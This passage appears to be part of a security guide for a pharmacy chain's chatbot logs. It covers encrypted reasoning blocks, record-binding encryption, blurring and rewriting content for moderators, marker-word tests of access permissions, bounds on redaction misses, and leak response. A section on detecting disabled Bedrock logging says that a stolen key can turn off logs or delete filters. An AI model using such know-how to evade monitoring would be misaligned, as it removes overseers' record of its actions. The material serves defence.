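Anthropic's main reason is to stop distillation, where someone trains a rival model on Claude's reasoning without permission. It also gives privacy as a reason for the account check, which should stop a stranger from using a leaked transcript. The check doesn't protect a company from its own staff, because Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same organisation.

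Honest operators can also fail the conversation check. Anthropic's *preserved thinking*, the developer guide to the same feature, lists changes that make later blocks invalid, several of them common. An operator will fail the check if it updates the current time in its system prompt with each request, or if it redacts a customer's name from an earlier message partway through the conversation. If the pharmacy uses one of these models, it can avoid the redaction problem by redacting a message before sending it for the first time, or by redacting only the copy in its log.

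The same lesson applies to the chain's own encrypted records. Suppose an employee has approval to read one customer's blocked answer. She copies the encrypted text of her neighbour's record into the viewing tool, and the tool decrypts it, because the text is genuine and the key is correct. The chain can prevent this with a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data:

1. When the software encrypts a record, it also feeds in the customer number and the conversation number. These stay readable, but the encrypted record is now tied to them.
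2. When a reviewer opens a case, the server looks up which customer and conversation her approval covers.
3. The server tries to decrypt the record with those numbers. If the record belongs to anyone else, decryption fails.

The numbers in step 2 have to come from the server's list of approvals. If the tool accepted whatever numbers the employee typed, she could type her neighbour's.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers use this kind of binding. They also suggest keeping the reasoning on the provider's own servers and giving operators only a random reference to it. Someone who stole a log would then have nothing to decrypt, but the provider would have to store far more data.

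They advise operators and anyone else who shares transcripts to delete the encrypted blocks first if the model has seen anything private. The pharmacy doesn't need these blocks in its log, so its software should delete the "signature" field from the logged copy and keep it only in the live conversation, where Claude may need it to finish using a tool.

### Blurring, greyscale and text

Redaction can also protect reviewers. Most of the research is about people who moderate images for online platforms, and companies such as Facebook already alter images for their moderators, according to *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026).

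*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested greyscale and blurring with moderators doing their normal work, and measured their mood, speed and accuracy. Greyscale was easy to set up and significantly changed how the work affected them. Full blur was hard to work with, which fits other results in which moderators made more mistakes as a fixed blur got stronger.

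Blurring only the disturbing part of an image reduced viewers' negative feelings by about 26 percent on average in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), and 103 of the roughly 107 participants could still interpret the image. They relied mostly on the unblurred parts, though, so a moderator could miss a violation if the only evidence is blurred. The participants also saw only a few images for a study, which is very different from reviewing them every day.

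Blurring works best when moderators can control it, for example by revealing part of an image with the mouse. This reduced distress without making moderators slower or less accurate. Those who could adjust the blur with a slider were also in a better mood than those who saw unaltered images, while those with a fixed blur were not. Having control may therefore be part of the benefit.

These results apply directly to photographs that customers upload to the pharmacy's chatbot, but only partly to text. A reviewer can see roughly what is happening in a blurred photograph, but she learns nothing from a blurred sentence until she can make out the words, and by then she has read it. Greyscale doesn't change black text on a white screen. *HateBuffer* (2025), which describes a tool that rewrites hate speech for moderators, notes that an earlier attempt to help text moderators by showing them relaxing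 images during breaks had no positive effect.

Rewriting is probably the closest text equivalent to blurring an image. It softens the wording but keeps the gist, so it suits insults better than dangerous instructions. Reviewers may also underestimate how serious a threat is if they see a softened version.

Letting reviewers control how much they see is the part most likely to work for text. The pharmacy chain's viewing tool could first show only a record's category and a one-sentence summary, then reveal one more sentence of the answer with each click. The reviewer could stop once she had seen enough to decide. The chain should count how often reviewers open the full text. If they do so for nearly every record, the tool only adds clicks, and shorter shifts would help them more.

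## Check the protections and respond to a leak

Even if the pharmacy chain has good rules about who can read what, an old account may still bypass them. The chain can find such gaps by planting harmless text in its own logs and trying to read it from each kind of account.

### Test with marker words

The chain has already used two made-up words to find its copies. A test of the protections works the same way, with a new number on the words each time so that old records don't confuse the search:

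1. On the test copy of the chatbot, put "quorvane2" in the system prompt and set the filter to block "zelbrin2" in answers.
2. Ask the chatbot to join "zel" to "brin2", and "pen" to "drusk2".
3. Check that the chat window shows the standard message. If the model wrote "zel-brin2", the filter may have let it through.
4. Label the record as dangerous text, so that the strictest permissions apply to it.
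5. Search for all three finished words in every place on the list of copies, including dashboards, exported files and a restored backup.
6. Repeat the search with an account of each role.

AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* explains that an operator can block a word in answers without blocking it in requests. The tester could therefore type "zelbrin2" in the request, but finding the word in a store wouldn't then prove that the store had kept the blocked answer, because the word would also be in the question.

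The test needs "pendrusk2" because Bedrock's trace repeats the blocked word, "zelbrin2", in the "match" field listed in AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord*. A tool that stores only the filter's findings will therefore still contain "zelbrin2". The filter doesn't match "pendrusk2", so that word should appear only where the answer does.

| What the search finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| "zelbrin2" and "pendrusk2" | The store contains the blocked answer |
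| Only "zelbrin2" | The store probably contains the filter's findings but not the answer |
| "quorvane2" | The store contains the system prompt |
| Nothing, in a store that should have the record | The test failed, logging is off, or the search can't read the files |
| Any of the words after the deletion date | The chain isn't deleting that copy |

An empty search result from a developer's account is evidence that access is blocked only if a reviewer's account can find the record in the same store. The tester can search Bedrock's compressed S3 files with Athena, a query service that AWS supports for these logs. A second test request should be larger than 100 KB, so that Bedrock stores it in a separate file.

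Under the chain's new permissions, the accounts should give these results:

| Account | Can read the blocked answer | Can read the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Only if she maintains it |
| Support agent | No | No |
| Safety reviewer | Yes | No |
| Security investigator without a case | No | No |
| Security investigator with a case for this record | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor | No | No |

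If an account can read more than it should, either its permissions are too broad or the chain doesn't cover every copy of the text. An account that can read too little is also a problem, because a reviewer who can't open the records they need may borrow a colleague's password. The tester should try the log search tool and the S3 files as well as the viewing tool, because the viewing tool may hide text that the same account can open elsewhere.

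In CloudWatch, a masked screen doesn't prove that an account is restricted, because even people with permission to see the original text see asterisks until they ask for it. AWS's *View unmasked data* describes three ways to ask: a menu option, a search command and a request from software. The tester should try all three on the fake email address. The permission to see unmasked data is part of AWS's standard "CloudWatchLogsFullAccess" policy, which the chain may have given to engineers who only needed to search the logs.

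### Estimate what redaction misses

A tool that masks one fake email address may still miss a real surname. A reviewer has to compare original records with their redacted versions to find out how often this happens.

Suppose one of the chain's safety reviewers checks 300 of the month's 8,000 sensitive items and finds that the tool hid every one. The tool may still miss some of the others. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses among n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance to 5 percent to get a 95 percent upper bound:

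upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 items, the bound is 0.99 percent, so up to about 80 of the 8,000 items could still be exposed. If the tool missed more than that, over 95 percent of samples this size would include at least one miss. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound.

Carter and Woolson warn against treating zero problems in a small sample as proof of safety. In their example of a cancer drug that can damage hearing, finding no hearing loss in seven patients would show only, with 90 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 31 percent.

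The bound rises quickly if the reviewer finds any misses:

| Misses in 300 items | Upper bound | Items that could be exposed each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 125 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 205 |

These figures hold only for a random sample. Redaction errors cluster around unusual names and unfamiliar languages, so a reviewer who picks short, clear records will probably see too few of them. She also can't choose from the items the tool flagged, because those exclude the ones it missed. A computer should pick 300 of the 4,000 blocked records at random. The reviewer should then find the sensitive items in each original and check one at random. Each record in the example has two sensitive items, so every item has the same chance of selection.

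Random sampling works badly for rare items. Suppose 40 of the 8,000 items could put someone in danger, such as a name on a suicidal message. A sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average, and more than a fifth of such samples would include none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the same kind of bound applies to subgroups. If the sample contained two of the 40 and the tool had hidden both, the upper bound for that group would be 78 percent. The reviewer should therefore check all 40 separately.

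The reviewer can miss things too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harmful events to ask how thorough the search was. The chain can measure how often the reviewer misses things by adding ten records with unredacted invented names. If the reviewer notices only eight, the upper bound on exposed items for a clean sample rises from about 80 to about 100.

### Look for misuse in access records

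People with authorized access can misuse it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends monitoring staff accounts for unusual activity and using deception technology, meaning decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to access. The pharmacy chain could create a record about an invented local politician and send an alert whenever someone opens it.

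| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | A scheduled transfer to a monitoring tool | Who started it and where the files went |
| View with no open case | Emergency access at night | Whether a manager received an alert |
| Repeated searches for one person | A long-running complaint | Whether the employee knows that person |
| Change to where logs go | A planned move | Who approved it and who owns the new destination |
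| Someone opens the decoy | A very broad search | What else that account opened |

AWS logs some of these events in CloudTrail, its record of actions in an account. When someone exports a CloudWatch log, AWS records the user, time, IP address and destination. CloudTrail's free event history covers only 90 days, so the chain would need to set up longer storage to keep these entries for two years.

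By default, CloudTrail doesn't record who downloads individual S3 files. AWS's *Logging data events* says that operators have to turn on these records and pay for them. Until the chain does this, an employee could copy Bedrock's log files without CloudTrail recording it. The chain can limit the cost by recording downloads only from the bucket that holds those files.

Reads inside CloudWatch may go unrecorded too. An answer to *tracking access to a CloudWatch log group* on AWS's re:Post forum said that CloudTrail didn't record two common ways of reading log entries. The answer is several years old and may be out of date, but the chain can check by opening a marker record from a test account and looking for that read in CloudTrail.

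### Detect changes to logging

Elastic's rule for disabled or redirected Bedrock logging searches CloudTrail every five minutes for two successful actions:

- "DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration", which turns the log off
- "PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration", which overwrites its settings and can send it somewhere else

Either action can be legitimate, for example during a move to new storage. An investigator should check whether the person is an approved administrator with a change request, and whether the chain owns and monitors any new destination. She should also check whether anyone read the logging settings shortly before the change or used the models shortly after it.

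If nobody approved the change, Elastic recommends restoring the log and reviewing what else the account did. It also advises limiting both actions to a few administrators. That matters because a stolen key for calling Bedrock's models may be enough to disable the log. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*, the standard policy for such keys also lets the holder delete filters.

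The chain should check what severity its own security software assigns to these alerts. Elastic rates the change as high severity, while Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Bedrock model invocation logging deletion* gives deletion a basic rating of low. If the chain's night staff respond only to high alerts, a low rating could leave an intruder undisturbed until morning.

Elastic's rule also has gaps. It doesn't cover failed attempts, which could be an early warning, or deletion of the stored files. It also depends on CloudTrail, so the chain needs a separate alert for changes to CloudTrail.

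Turning off Bedrock's log would keep 4,000 blocked outputs a month out of it, but copies elsewhere would remain. If someone stole a key, investigators would have no log of the prompts and answers, like the victims Permiso studied. Elastic's other alerts that read Bedrock's prompts and answers would stop working, and the rule for disabled logging would be useless because an intruder would have no log to turn off.

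The chain would do better to keep the log, send it only to S3, restrict who can decrypt it, and delete the text after 30 days.

### Respond to a leak in order

Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password. Her account still has an old permission to export logs, and the intruder uses it to take seven days of records from CloudWatch. They contain about 233,000 requests, including about 930 blocked outputs, 47 of them dangerous. The chain should respond in this order:

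1. Close access. Disable the account and end its open sessions, which a password change alone may not do.
2. Preserve evidence. Save the access records and CloudTrail history, and pause automatic deletion of the affected records. Tickets and emails should identify dangerous records by number, without copying the text.
3. Work out which records the intruder read. CloudTrail's entry for an export includes the start and end of the period it covers.
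4. Replace any passwords or keys in the exported prompts and conversations, and check whether anyone has used them since the leak.
5. Notify the people affected, the provider where its contract requires it, and any regulator the law names.
6. Support the staff who have to read the leaked material.
7. Correct the cause, and repeat the marker test.

These steps can overlap. If the intruder is already using a password from a prompt, replacing that password is part of closing access. NIST notes that leaving an attacker connected can help investigators learn more, but delays recovery. The added information does not justify the delay when the attacker is reading customers' medical questions.

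The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that it can be hard to prove what data an intruder accessed in an AI system without the right logs, including prompts and tool calls. If the chain has no record of individual reads, it should assume that the intruder saw everything the account could open.

A company may have to report a leak before it finishes investigating. Under the GDPR, it generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can send further details later. If the risk to customers is high, the company also needs to tell them promptly, and the message should explain which of their details leaked so that they can recognise a fake email claiming to be from the pharmacy.

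The 47 dangerous texts stay dangerous after a leak. The chain can make every copy of a leaked password useless by replacing the password, but nobody can make instructions for misusing a medicine stop working. The chain can ask websites to remove published copies and warn anyone the texts name or target, but it can't know who has saved a copy. Its public statement shouldn't quote the texts or describe the methods, since that would help more people find them.

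One reviewer could also end up reading all 47 texts in a day to work out what leaked, several times the usual number. The chain should first sort the records by category, split the reading among several reviewers, and open the full text only when reading it would change whom to warn or what to do. Anyone who saw the material by accident, such as an engineer restoring a backup, should get the same support.

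The stolen password was the immediate cause of this leak, but NIST recommends looking for underlying causes too. One here is that nobody removed the engineer's old permission. Other accounts may have the same permission, so the chain should check them all before repeating the marker test.

NIST also recommends giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Wiz's researchers had to search for an address to contact DeepSeek, and records stay exposed during such a search. A security contact on the pharmacy's website would let a stranger report a leak without that delay.
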